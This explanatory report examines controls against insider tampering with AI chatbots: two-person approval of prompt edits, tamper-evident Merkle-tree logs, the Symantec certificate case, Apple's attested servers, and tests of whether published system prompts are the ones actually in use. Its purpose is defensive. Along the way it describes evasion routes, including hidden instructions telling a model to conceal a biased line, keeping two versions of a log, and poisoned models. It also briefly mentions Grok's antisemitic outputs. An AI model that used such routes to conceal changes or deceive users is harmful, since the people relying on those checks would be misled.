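Collusion happens, as the Douyin bribery case showed. Companies can make it harder by choosing the approver at random. If an insider has one accomplice among 20 eligible approvers, a random choice picks the accomplice 5% of the time. But if the insider can withdraw and resubmit the edit to get a new random approver, the chance of drawing the accomplice at least once passes 50% after 14 attempts. The system should therefore keep the same approver when someone resubmits an edit.

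Reviewers may also approve an incomplete prompt. Many prompts are templates with blanks, which software fills in for each conversation with the date, the user's saved preferences, search results or current notices. Suppose the painkiller chatbot's template has a blank for safety notices, and the marketing department can write to the database that fills it. A marketing employee could insert an instruction to recommend one brand without altering the reviewed template. The company can restrict some blanks to a fixed format, such as a date, and apply the same approval rule to any database that supplies free text. It cannot review users' words or live search results in advance, and Spradlin and colleagues concede that not all settings can be treated as code.

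An executive may be able to order the edit, the approval and the exception. Requiring review for changes to the rules themselves helps a little, because someone has to put the exception in writing and a colleague has to accept it. But that colleague may be under the same pressure as the engineers who boosted Musk's posts at Twitter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate much of AI research, developers should have controls strong enough to stop any insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on using the company's models. It also recommends that developers account for unauthorised modification of models. Anthropic presents this as advice for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

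An approver the chief executive cannot dismiss would be harder to pressure. Anthropic has committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company with deeper access than outside testers usually get. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support such access and protect the evaluators' independence. The company has not said that these evaluators would see prompt changes or could block them.

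### The cost in speed

If a company makes ten prompt edits a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, a second person would spend two and a half hours a week reviewing them. Testing would cause a longer delay. If the company tries each edit on 1% of users for a day, and tests one at a time to trace any problem to its source, it can release at most seven of the ten each week. It could combine several edits into one release, but faults would then be harder to trace.

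Delay can also harm users. A mandatory waiting period would have delayed the prompt edit that OpenAI made on a Sunday night to curb GPT-4o's flattery. This is a good reason to allow fast rollback to approved text, but a weaker reason to let one person write new text, since a company with staff working on a Sunday night can usually find a second person to review the change.

Companies can also use a lighter process for trivial edits, such as correcting a spelling mistake. The person making an edit should not decide whether it is trivial, because a saboteur would call every edit trivial. Software could allow the lighter process only for parts of the prompt that the company has listed in advance, and any change to that list would need full review.

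Common code-hosting services can already require a set number of approvals for every change, and Spradlin and colleagues argue that extending such controls to settings is usually much easier than building a separate approval system. They think more elaborate measures, such as detailed signed records of every build, suit large or especially sensitive organisations. Google found adoption easier because most of its teams already shared a repository, review process and release system, and because it began with volunteers before making the check mandatory. An AI developer whose prompts are spread across several databases and products would have to bring them together first.

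## Logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

Change control produces records of who proposed an edit, who approved it and who used emergency access. Companies usually keep these in an audit log, a file or database to which software adds a line for each event. The log is supposed to check administrators, but whoever administers the machine that stores it can often delete or rewrite lines. A company can send copies to a second machine run by different people, which works unless those people cooperate with the insider or report to the same executive.

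In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the person running the log is completely untrustworthy. They consider it impractical to stop such a person from changing records they hold, so they aim to guarantee that somebody else can detect the change.

### Linking each entry to the one before

The basic idea comes from Haber and Stornetta's *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991), which proposed ways to prove when someone created a digital file and to make back-dating infeasible even if the time-stamping service helped the cheat. One was to link the fingerprints of all submitted documents in a single list, which engineers now call a hash chain.

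Suppose a company changes its painkiller chatbot's system prompt eight times. For each change it logs the time, the author's account, the approver's account and a hash of the new text. It hashes the first entry to get link 1. It then hashes link 1 together with the hash of the second entry to get link 2, and so on:

link *n* = hash(link *n* − 1, hash of entry *n*)

Suppose entry 6 records a change telling the chatbot to prefer medicines with recently published safety data, and an insider later rewrites the entry to hide who approved the change. That alters link 6, which alters link 7 and, in turn, link 8. Anyone who kept a copy of the original link 8 can recalculate the chain and find that the new link 8 is different.

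Without such a copy, the chain gives no protection, because the insider can instantly recalculate links 6 to 8. The company therefore has to send the latest link regularly to someone the insider cannot influence. If it sends the link once a day, the insider has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries.

The recipient stores only 32 bytes and does not learn what the entries contain, unless the contents are easy to guess. A log entry that contains only a rating from 1 to 5 has one of five possible hashes, which anyone can calculate. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this guessing.

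A hash chain is slow to check because confirming that one entry is in the chain requires the hash of every later entry. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of a million, that is about 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report 800 megabytes, compared with 3 kilobytes for their alternative.

### Hashing in pairs

That alternative is based on the Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The company hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. This last hash is the root. If A to H are the hashes of the eight prompt changes, the tree looks like this:

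| Level | Hashes | What each one covers |
|---|---|---|
| Root | ABCDEFGH | All eight entries |
| Fours | ABCD, EFGH | Four entries |
| Pairs | AB, CD, EF, GH | Two entries |
| Single entries | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | One entry |

An auditor who holds the root wants to know whether the sixth change is in the log. The company sends the entry and three hashes: E, GH and ABCD. The auditor does the following:

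1. Hashes the entry to get F.
2. Hashes E and F together to get EF.
3. Hashes EF and GH together to get EFGH.
4. Hashes ABCD and EFGH together, and compares the result with the root.

If the two roots match, the entry is in the log exactly as the auditor received it. This is called an inclusion proof. To pass off a false entry, the company would have to find different inputs that produce the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

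Each successive hash in the proof covers the other half of a group twice as large, so doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Logs rarely contain exactly eight entries, or any other power of two. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives a rule for any number. It is an experimental specification, RFC 9162, that replaced RFC 6962 of 2013. With *n* entries, let *k* be the largest power of two smaller than *n*. The root is the hash of two smaller roots, one for the first *k* entries and one for the rest. A log of six entries therefore has the root hash(ABCD, EF). The specification also puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing, so that no one can present a pair of hashes as an entry.

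### Proving that an earlier log is part of a later one

When a log grows from six entries to eight, an auditor who saw the earlier version will want to check that the first six entries are unchanged. A single consistency proof can show this, without a separate inclusion proof for each entry. The company sends the hashes ABCD, EF and GH. The auditor hashes ABCD and EF together, which should give the old root. The auditor then hashes EF and GH to get EFGH, and hashes ABCD with EFGH, which should give the new root.

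Suppose an insider rewrote entry 3 between the old root and the new one. The original value of ABCD would produce only the old root, and the altered value only the new one. No single value produces both, so the proof fails. In a log of a million entries, the proof takes at most 21 hashes, and the auditor doesn't need to see the entries.

These calculations take little computing time. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core. At that speed, a company could log a million post-training examples in under ten minutes. A chatbot that logged one event for each of 10 million daily conversations would average about 116 events per second.

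### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, showing its own servers one that contains the sixth prompt change and the outside auditor one that omits it. Each log is consistent with its own earlier versions, so each passes every test described so far. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log could evade their auditing mechanisms this way, and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

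People who see the log can guard against this by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues call the comparison "gossip" and leave the details to further research. In Crosby and Wallach's design, anyone who adds an entry immediately passes the signed root they receive to outside auditors, and at least one auditor has to be honest.

A stricter arrangement uses witnesses, outside organisations that each remember the last root they approved. When the log grows, a witness checks the consistency proof and signs the new root only if it passes. Servers and auditors ignore any root that lacks enough signatures. If there are five witnesses and a root needs three signatures, two conflicting logs would need six signatures in total. At least one witness would have to sign both, so a single dishonest witness could be enough to make the deception work. If a root needs four signatures, at least three witnesses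 would have to cheat, but the log would then stop whenever two witnesses were offline.

Witnesses add little if they all depend on the company. A chief executive who can pressure a colleague into approving a prompt can also pressure a contractor into signing a root. A university, a regulator or a rival developer would be harder to influence. Since witnesses handle only hashes, a developer could use a rival as a witness without showing it any prompts.

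### How public logs exposed Symantec's certificates

The best evidence that such logs work comes from website security. When a browser connects to google.com, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that the server belongs to that address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these statements, and an employee who issues a false one could help somebody impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public Merkle tree logs, where site owners can look for certificates they did not request.

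On 14 September 2015 an authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a pre-certificate for an Extended Validation certificate for google.com, which Google had not requested. Extended Validation certificates require stricter identity checks, and Certificate Transparency treats a pre-certificate as a commitment to issue the certificate. According to *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015), Google found the pre-certificate in the public logs, and Symantec then traced it to internal testing. Google's Chrome browser had required authorities to log Extended Validation certificates since January of that year.

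Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) says that staff misused a testing tool and did not follow the approval process. In the first version, dated 2 October, the company described an "exhaustive review" of more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995. The review found 23 that staff had issued improperly for domains belonging to Google, the browser maker Opera and three other organisations.

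Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", writes Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. Symantec reopened its investigation and found another 164, so its first review had caught about one in eight of the improper certificates it eventually acknowledged that month for other people's domains. It also admitted to about 2,500 for domains that nobody had registered. (Google gives 2,458 and Symantec 2,548, perhaps because one of them transposed two digits.)

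Symantec dismissed three employees and blamed "specific individuals" who had broken its policies, according to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record kept by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla concluded from the numbers that issuing such certificates appeared to have been common practice at Symantec, and dates the practice back to 2009. Symantec later said, according to the same record, that the staff who checked requests did not consistently follow every step when the request came from a colleague.

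When a company blames individuals for an unauthorised change, it usually controls all the evidence, as xAI did. But outsiders could check Symantec's account against records the company could not edit, and that account changed within days. Nobody has shown that the Symantec employees meant any harm. Symantec says its tool destroyed the secret keys needed to use the certificates, and Google had no reason to believe that users were at risk.

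The case also shows that a log's usefulness depends on what goes into it. Most kinds of certificate did not have to be logged in 2015, and Sleevi thought that logging them all might have exposed the problem sooner. Google announced that from June 2016 Chrome might show warnings for new Symantec certificates that did not comply with its logging policy. After further problems at Symantec, browser makers agreed to phase out trust in its certificates from 2018.

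### Apple's log of server software

Apple applied the same idea to AI in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public append-only log containing a measurement, or fingerprint, of all the code that runs on these servers. Special hardware in each server signs a statement of which software the server has started, a process called attestation. The user's device compares this statement with the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

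An Apple engineer who secretly installed altered software on a server would therefore receive no readable requests. An engineer who got a malicious release approved and logged would succeed for a while, but could not remove the log entry without being noticed. Apple promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software update comes out first. Outsiders can use the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check the log's consistency and download the releases.

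Apple built the system mainly to protect users' privacy, but the refusal works just as well against tampering because it happens on the user's own device, which the staff who run the servers do not control. But Apple also writes the software that makes this refusal, so outsiders need to examine that too. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered it on mobile devices and opened hidden interfaces that let them send their own queries and benchmark the model.

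In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use chips from NVIDIA and Intel. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple now also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one compromised supplier should not be enough to forge it. Apple said these protections would be phased in during a summer preview.

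The log makes the code open to inspection, but inspecting a model is much harder. Apple says the same integrity protection covers the code and model files on each server. That would stop someone from swapping the model on one machine, but a backdoor planted during training would already be in the approved file.

### A log for prompts, weights and training data

The append-only log proposed in the LLM Scalability Risk Index and the signed chain in Training Witnesses, both described earlier, use parts of this design for training data. Developers who sign their weights with Sigstore can also have each signature recorded in a public log.

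A prompt log could work much like Apple's. The server would load a new prompt only if it came with an inclusion proof for a root that enough witnesses had signed. Certificate logs let a certificate be used before it is logged, once the log has signed a promise to add it within a fixed time. Laurie and colleagues calculate that an improper certificate could be in use for up to twice that time before anyone can audit it. That is too long for a prompt, which can reach millions of users within minutes, so the server should wait for the inclusion proof. The company should also log every return to an older prompt. Otherwise the log would not show which version was live on a given day.

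Such a log would have made xAI's account of the May 2025 prompt edit easier to test. The company could have published the edited and repaired texts, and outsiders could have checked both texts and their times against roots that the witnesses had already signed. If the edit had bypassed the log as well as the review process, the server would have refused to load it.

In the July incident, the retired instructions reached Grok through a code update, so a log that covered only the official prompt file could have missed them. To catch such a change, the server would have to check all the fixed text it is about to send to the model against the log, wherever that text comes from. Text that differs in each conversation, such as search results, cannot be logged in advance, but the company can log the code that inserts it.

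### What a log cannot catch

A tamper-evident log proves that a record has not changed since it was made, but the record may have been false from the start. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user could insert "garbage", and promise only that nobody can hide or alter it later without detection. If an insider approves an edit with a colleague's stolen password, the log will permanently show the colleague's account. If two people approve a poisoned dataset, the log will accurately record its hash.

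Unlogged changes go unnoticed unless the server blocks them, and an administrator may be able to turn that block off. To address this, Apple has each server's hardware report the software it runs, and a device outside the data centre checks the report. An ordinary chatbot website has no such independent check, because the company supplies both the server and the page in the user's browser. The company could let an outside auditor check the hardware's reports, but users would then depend on that auditor.

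Somebody also has to read the log. Crosby and Wallach write that "if the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected". According to Mozilla, Symantec's audit for the year to November 2015 listed a failure to review application and system logs. In the certificate system, domain owners have the strongest reason to check the logs and are best able to judge the entries. Google, for example, knew which certificates it had requested, so it could recognise one that it had not.

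Nobody outside an AI company can use the log to identify an improper prompt change. A witness sees only hashes, and a drug manufacturer whose product the chatbot has begun to disparage cannot tell which entry to ask about. Inside the company, software can match each log entry to an approved request and report any entry without one. This would catch an edit that skipped review, but not one that a chief executive had ordered through the normal process, because that entry would match its request.

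An executive would face the risk later, because a court or regulator with the power to demand the text behind an entry could check it against the witnessed root. The company could not supply a more innocent version, but it could claim to have lost the text, since a log of hashes does not preserve the documents. That would be suspicious, particularly if the text of other entries from the same week had survived, though the company may have had a legitimate reason to delete some records, such as privacy law. Crosby and Wallach's design allows the log to discard old entries under rules agreed in advance and still prove that it discarded nothing else.

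## Published system prompts as an outside check

Some developers publish their chatbots' system prompts because a log of hashes doesn't show outsiders what instructions a chatbot received. Anyone can then check the prompts for biased lines, but the check is reliable only if the servers use the published text.

### Who publishes what

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared developers' practices in July and November 2025. Both times it found that Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. In July it noted that anyone running Meta's openly released models could choose the prompt, but that Meta kept its own service's prompt private. In November it recorded no transparency about system prompts at Meta or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

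Anthropic has published its system prompts regularly since August 2024. xAI started nine months later, in May 2025, after the edit about South Africa. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* called xAI's release a first for a frontier AI company, despite Anthropic's earlier releases.

| Developer | November 2025 | Latest evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published for the Claude website and apps | Still published, with stated gaps |
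| xAI | Published for Grok's website, its bot on X and its API | Possibly no update for six months by the end of May |
| OpenAI | Not published | Not published for ChatGPT |
| Google | Not published | Not published for Gemini |
| Meta | Not published | No sign of a change |

Anthropic discloses some of the gaps. In November 2026, its *System prompts* page stated that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The published updates also do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software uses the model.

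Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, points out that Anthropic's published prompts also leave out the tool descriptions, which explain to the model what each tool does and when to use it. He asked Claude for exact copies and got a list of 23 tools. An insider could bias answers by editing these descriptions. For example, an instruction in the search tool's description to prefer one drug manufacturer's website could change the chatbot's advice on painkillers without changing the published prompt.

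Anthropic can also add text during a conversation. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a prompt it published dated 9 November, lists six kinds of reminder or warning that the company may send the model when a filter is triggered or some other condition is met. It describes the purpose of one but does not give the wording of any.

xAI's repository covered more products. In November 2025 it held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, and even the text that xAI inserts ahead of other developers' API requests. xAI stores these prompts as templates, and a published template does not fix the text that software fills in at run time.

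xAI may since have stopped updating the repository. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks public code, listed the last change as six months old. *System Prompts Leaks*, a community collection of prompts that users have extracted from chatbots, includes one for Grok 4.2, which is newer than any model on the institute's list. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products, although he had followed xAI's repository closely the year before. This evidence is indirect, and xAI may have made changes that the tracker missed.

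xAI still uses publication to repair trust. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, its programming tool, had uploaded all the files in a folder to the company's servers. xAI switched off the uploads and published the tool's source code, about 844,530 lines, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*. Musk also promised to publish all of X's code, as reported by Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*. Because Grok Build runs on the user's own computer, a suspicious user can build the program from the published code and run that copy. Users cannot do this with a prompt on xAI's servers.

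Programming tools are also a partial exception at OpenAI. In April 2026, Willison quoted the base instructions that OpenAI's Codex tool gives to GPT-5.5. For ChatGPT and Gemini, outsiders depend on collections of extracted prompts.

### Whether publication has caught anything

Published prompts have revealed several changes, all of which the companies appear to have made deliberately. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) traced xAI's edits during one week of July 2025. On 12 July, days after deleting the line about politically incorrect claims, xAI added a line that allowed politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated. On 15 July it deleted a line that told Grok it was "okay with vulgarity".

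Willison (2025) found another edit from that week. After Grok gave its surname as Hitler, xAI instructed it not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later extended the rule to cases where the user asked for a search. Anthropic's prompts also show that, within a few months, the company went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic versions of it.

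This kind of record lets readers see a policy change without waiting for an announcement. It can also rule out explanations for a model's behavior. Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* noted that the model's official prompt contained no instruction to do so. This pointed to the model's training instead.

The repository was incomplete when outsiders most needed it. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the published history did not contain the line about not being afraid to offend, which xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025. He concluded that xAI's manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job" and urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. The technology blogger Gruber (2025) wrote that publishing prompt changes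 had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after May, and that the company evidently did not publish all of them.

The mismatch does not show bad faith, since the old lines would not belong in the repository's history if xAI had retired them before opening it in May 2025. But anyone who consulted the repository on 8 July to find out why Grok was praising Hitler would have read a different prompt from the one in use.

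Willison later corrected a separate claim in the same post. He had reported that Grok 4 Heavy, available on a $300-a-month plan, had measures to stop it from revealing its prompt, which seemed to contradict xAI's earlier openness. He then added that this might be a display fault, because the prompt contained formatting tags that the website failed to show. In a further update, he wrote that the text another user had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching. He concluded that outsiders could not tell. The correction does not affect his point about the missing line.

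There appears to be no public case of someone finding an unauthorised edit by reading a published prompt. This is unsurprising, because an insider who bypasses review has no reason to copy the edit into a public repository. In February 2025, users found the instruction to ignore sources about Musk and Trump by reading Grok's live prompt. To detect tampering, outsiders have to compare the published prompt with the one the servers are using.

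### Testing whether the published prompt is the live one

| Test | What a match supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the chatbot for its prompt and compare the texts | The model received the published text | Lines the model withholds, and other users' prompts |
| Run the published prompt through the API and compare the answers | The two behave alike on the questions asked | Other subjects, and tampering that also affects the API |
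| Compare today's answers with answers saved earlier | Nothing large has changed since then | Tampering from before the first sample |

The simplest test is to ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions. The model may paraphrase them, leave parts out or invent them, so a single extraction is weak evidence. Testers can get stronger evidence by repeating the request from several accounts in new conversations, because a model is unlikely to invent the same thousand words each time.

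Extracting a prompt repeatedly does not rule out omissions, since an insider who adds a biased line can also add an instruction never to reveal it. Neumann and colleagues report that most platforms already tell their models to keep the prompt secret, so such an instruction would not stand out. A refusal can also have an innocent cause, as Willison found with Grok 4 Heavy.

Another method compares answers, so it does not rely on the model to describe its own prompt. The tester asks a set of questions many times through the API, using the published prompt, and then asks the live chatbot the same questions. If both use the same prompt, weights and settings, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance.

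Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a suitable statistical test for a related problem, finding out whether a company that hosts a model has secretly altered it. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character. They then calculate:

distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

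Suppose the API gives the answers CAT and CAR, and the live chatbot gives DOG and DOT. Each pair matches in two positions. Of the four pairings across the two sets, only CAT and DOT match, in one position, so the average is 0.25. The distance is 2 + 2 − (2 × 0.25) = 3.5. If both sets came from the same source, the distance would average zero. To judge whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets give a distance at least as large.

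With 25 questions and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compression of the model or a hidden watermark in its output, with a 5% false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers they tested, and its services all passed. The researchers say they did not share the work with any provider before publication.

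For prompts, the method is much less conclusive. Gao and colleagues could run Meta's public weights as a trusted reference. Outsiders do not have the weights of Claude or Grok, so their only reference is the developer's own API, which an insider may also have altered. The chatbot and the API can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as unpublished prompt versions and tools. Anthropic also sends some questions meant for its Fable 5 model to Claude Opus 5, in under 5% of sessions on average. A tester who found a difference would have to rule out all of these explanations before suspecting tampering.

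A match is also limited evidence. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying models' outputs, points out that such tests check only whether the answers fit the reference model's overall distribution. A broad set of questions would probably miss an instruction that affects only advice on painkillers. A tester who already suspected that subject could test it directly. If the edit raised the share of answers recommending one brand from 40% to 60%, about 100 answers from each source would give an 80% chance of detecting it, while a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 from each. But a tester who checked 100 subjects this way, allowing a 5% false alarm rate on each, should expect about five false alarms. The server could also use the altered prompt only for certain users, and the tester might not be one of them.

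### Changes that no prompt reveals

Reading a published system prompt cannot reveal a poisoned dataset or a swapped model, even if the text is complete. If the prompt told a chatbot to compare medicines fairly, a clean model and a poisoned one would both receive that instruction, but only the clean one would follow it.

Comparing a model's answers over time can sometimes reveal a change to its weights. When Gao and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, their test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data. The test worked even when the examples were computer code and the test questions came from Wikipedia. It might therefore detect an insider's retraining of a released model, but it cannot distinguish tampering from an approved update. It would also miss poisoning that happened before release, because the earlier answers would come from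 the same poisoned model.

### Arguments over publication

The usual objection is that publication helps people attack the model. Users who know the exact wording of a rule can look for requests it doesn't cover, and outsiders who know the layout of a prompt can write text that imitates it. Supporters can reply that collections of extracted prompts are already public, so determined attackers have them and secrecy mainly keeps the text from people who wouldn't look for it. This argument is persuasive for general instructions but less so for a passage describing how the company detects abuse, which it may have good reason to withhold.

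Developers may also regard prompts as trade secrets, since a prompt can result from months of testing and may mention unannounced products. But competitors can extract prompts too, and much of a chatbot's value lies in its weights. xAI let anyone reuse its published prompts under a licence that requires them to share derivative works on the same terms. The objection about unannounced products is harder to answer, although a company could publish those lines at launch.

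For insider tampering, the most serious objection is that publishing prompts may falsely reassure people. Someone who sees a harmless prompt in an official repository may stop suspecting the chatbot, which would help an insider who had altered the live version. The events of July 2025 show that this can happen by accident. A company can reduce the risk by saying what the published prompts leave out, as Anthropic now does for some omissions, but few users are likely to read the notice.

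Neumann and colleagues asked 109 people, most of whom used AI at least weekly, how much transparency they wanted about system prompts. Of these, 73% considered the security risks of publishing prompts a valid concern and 40% thought the same of political misuse, yet 89% wanted some transparency. Only 27% wanted the full text, while 23% preferred summaries. The sample is small and provides little evidence about people who rarely use AI. It suggests that most users would leave the checking to a few enthusiasts and journalists, and that a summary would satisfy many users. A summary would be nearly useless against tampering, because the person who wrote it could leave out the tampered line.

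### Official demands for disclosure

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on the language models that the federal government buys. Under the White House text, developers must not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the disclosure requirement by revealing the system prompt or by providing specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so a developer could comply without showing anyone its prompt. Officials must also avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

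The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, agencies must ask vendors for basic documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, but may ask for system prompts and safety filter details only for certain uses. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies and should also review existing contracts. Lawfare objected that vendors would evaluate themselves and that existing contracts got a "free pass". The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued its own letter on the principles.

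These rules target bias that a company hides from its customers, so they could apply to a slant an executive secretly ordered. They would do less against a later edit by an employee. An agency that received the prompt when it signed the contract would not know about a change six months later unless the contract required the vendor to report it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to include the system prompt in their report on each model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Signatories send the report to the European AI Office, so users cannot compare the prompt with the output they see.

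### Making publication a real check

Willison's proposal for automatic updates would remove the delay and the need for someone to remember to copy the file. A stronger version would make publication part of the release, and the servers would reject any prompt the company had not published.

The company would also have to publish the complete text, including every version of the prompt, the tool descriptions and any reminders it adds during a conversation. If a passage has to stay secret for a while, the company could publish its hash immediately and the text later.

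A public append-only log would stop the company from removing old versions of a system prompt. The company would also need to prove which prompt its servers had loaded, for example through hardware reports like those Apple's servers send to users' devices. Without that proof, outsiders would still have to rely on extraction and statistics. No leading chatbot developer appears to offer both the log and the proof.

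Readers also need a convenient way to see changes. Willison had to turn Anthropic's published pages into a version history before he could compare two prompts line by line. A developer could publish its prompts as a version history and alert users to each change. In the survey, 55% of participants wanted information about the prompt when the system was updated.

Complete publication would also constrain senior executives, because a biased line ordered by a chief executive would be as visible as one added by an engineer. But it might encourage an executive who wanted a hidden slant to put it into the training data instead.
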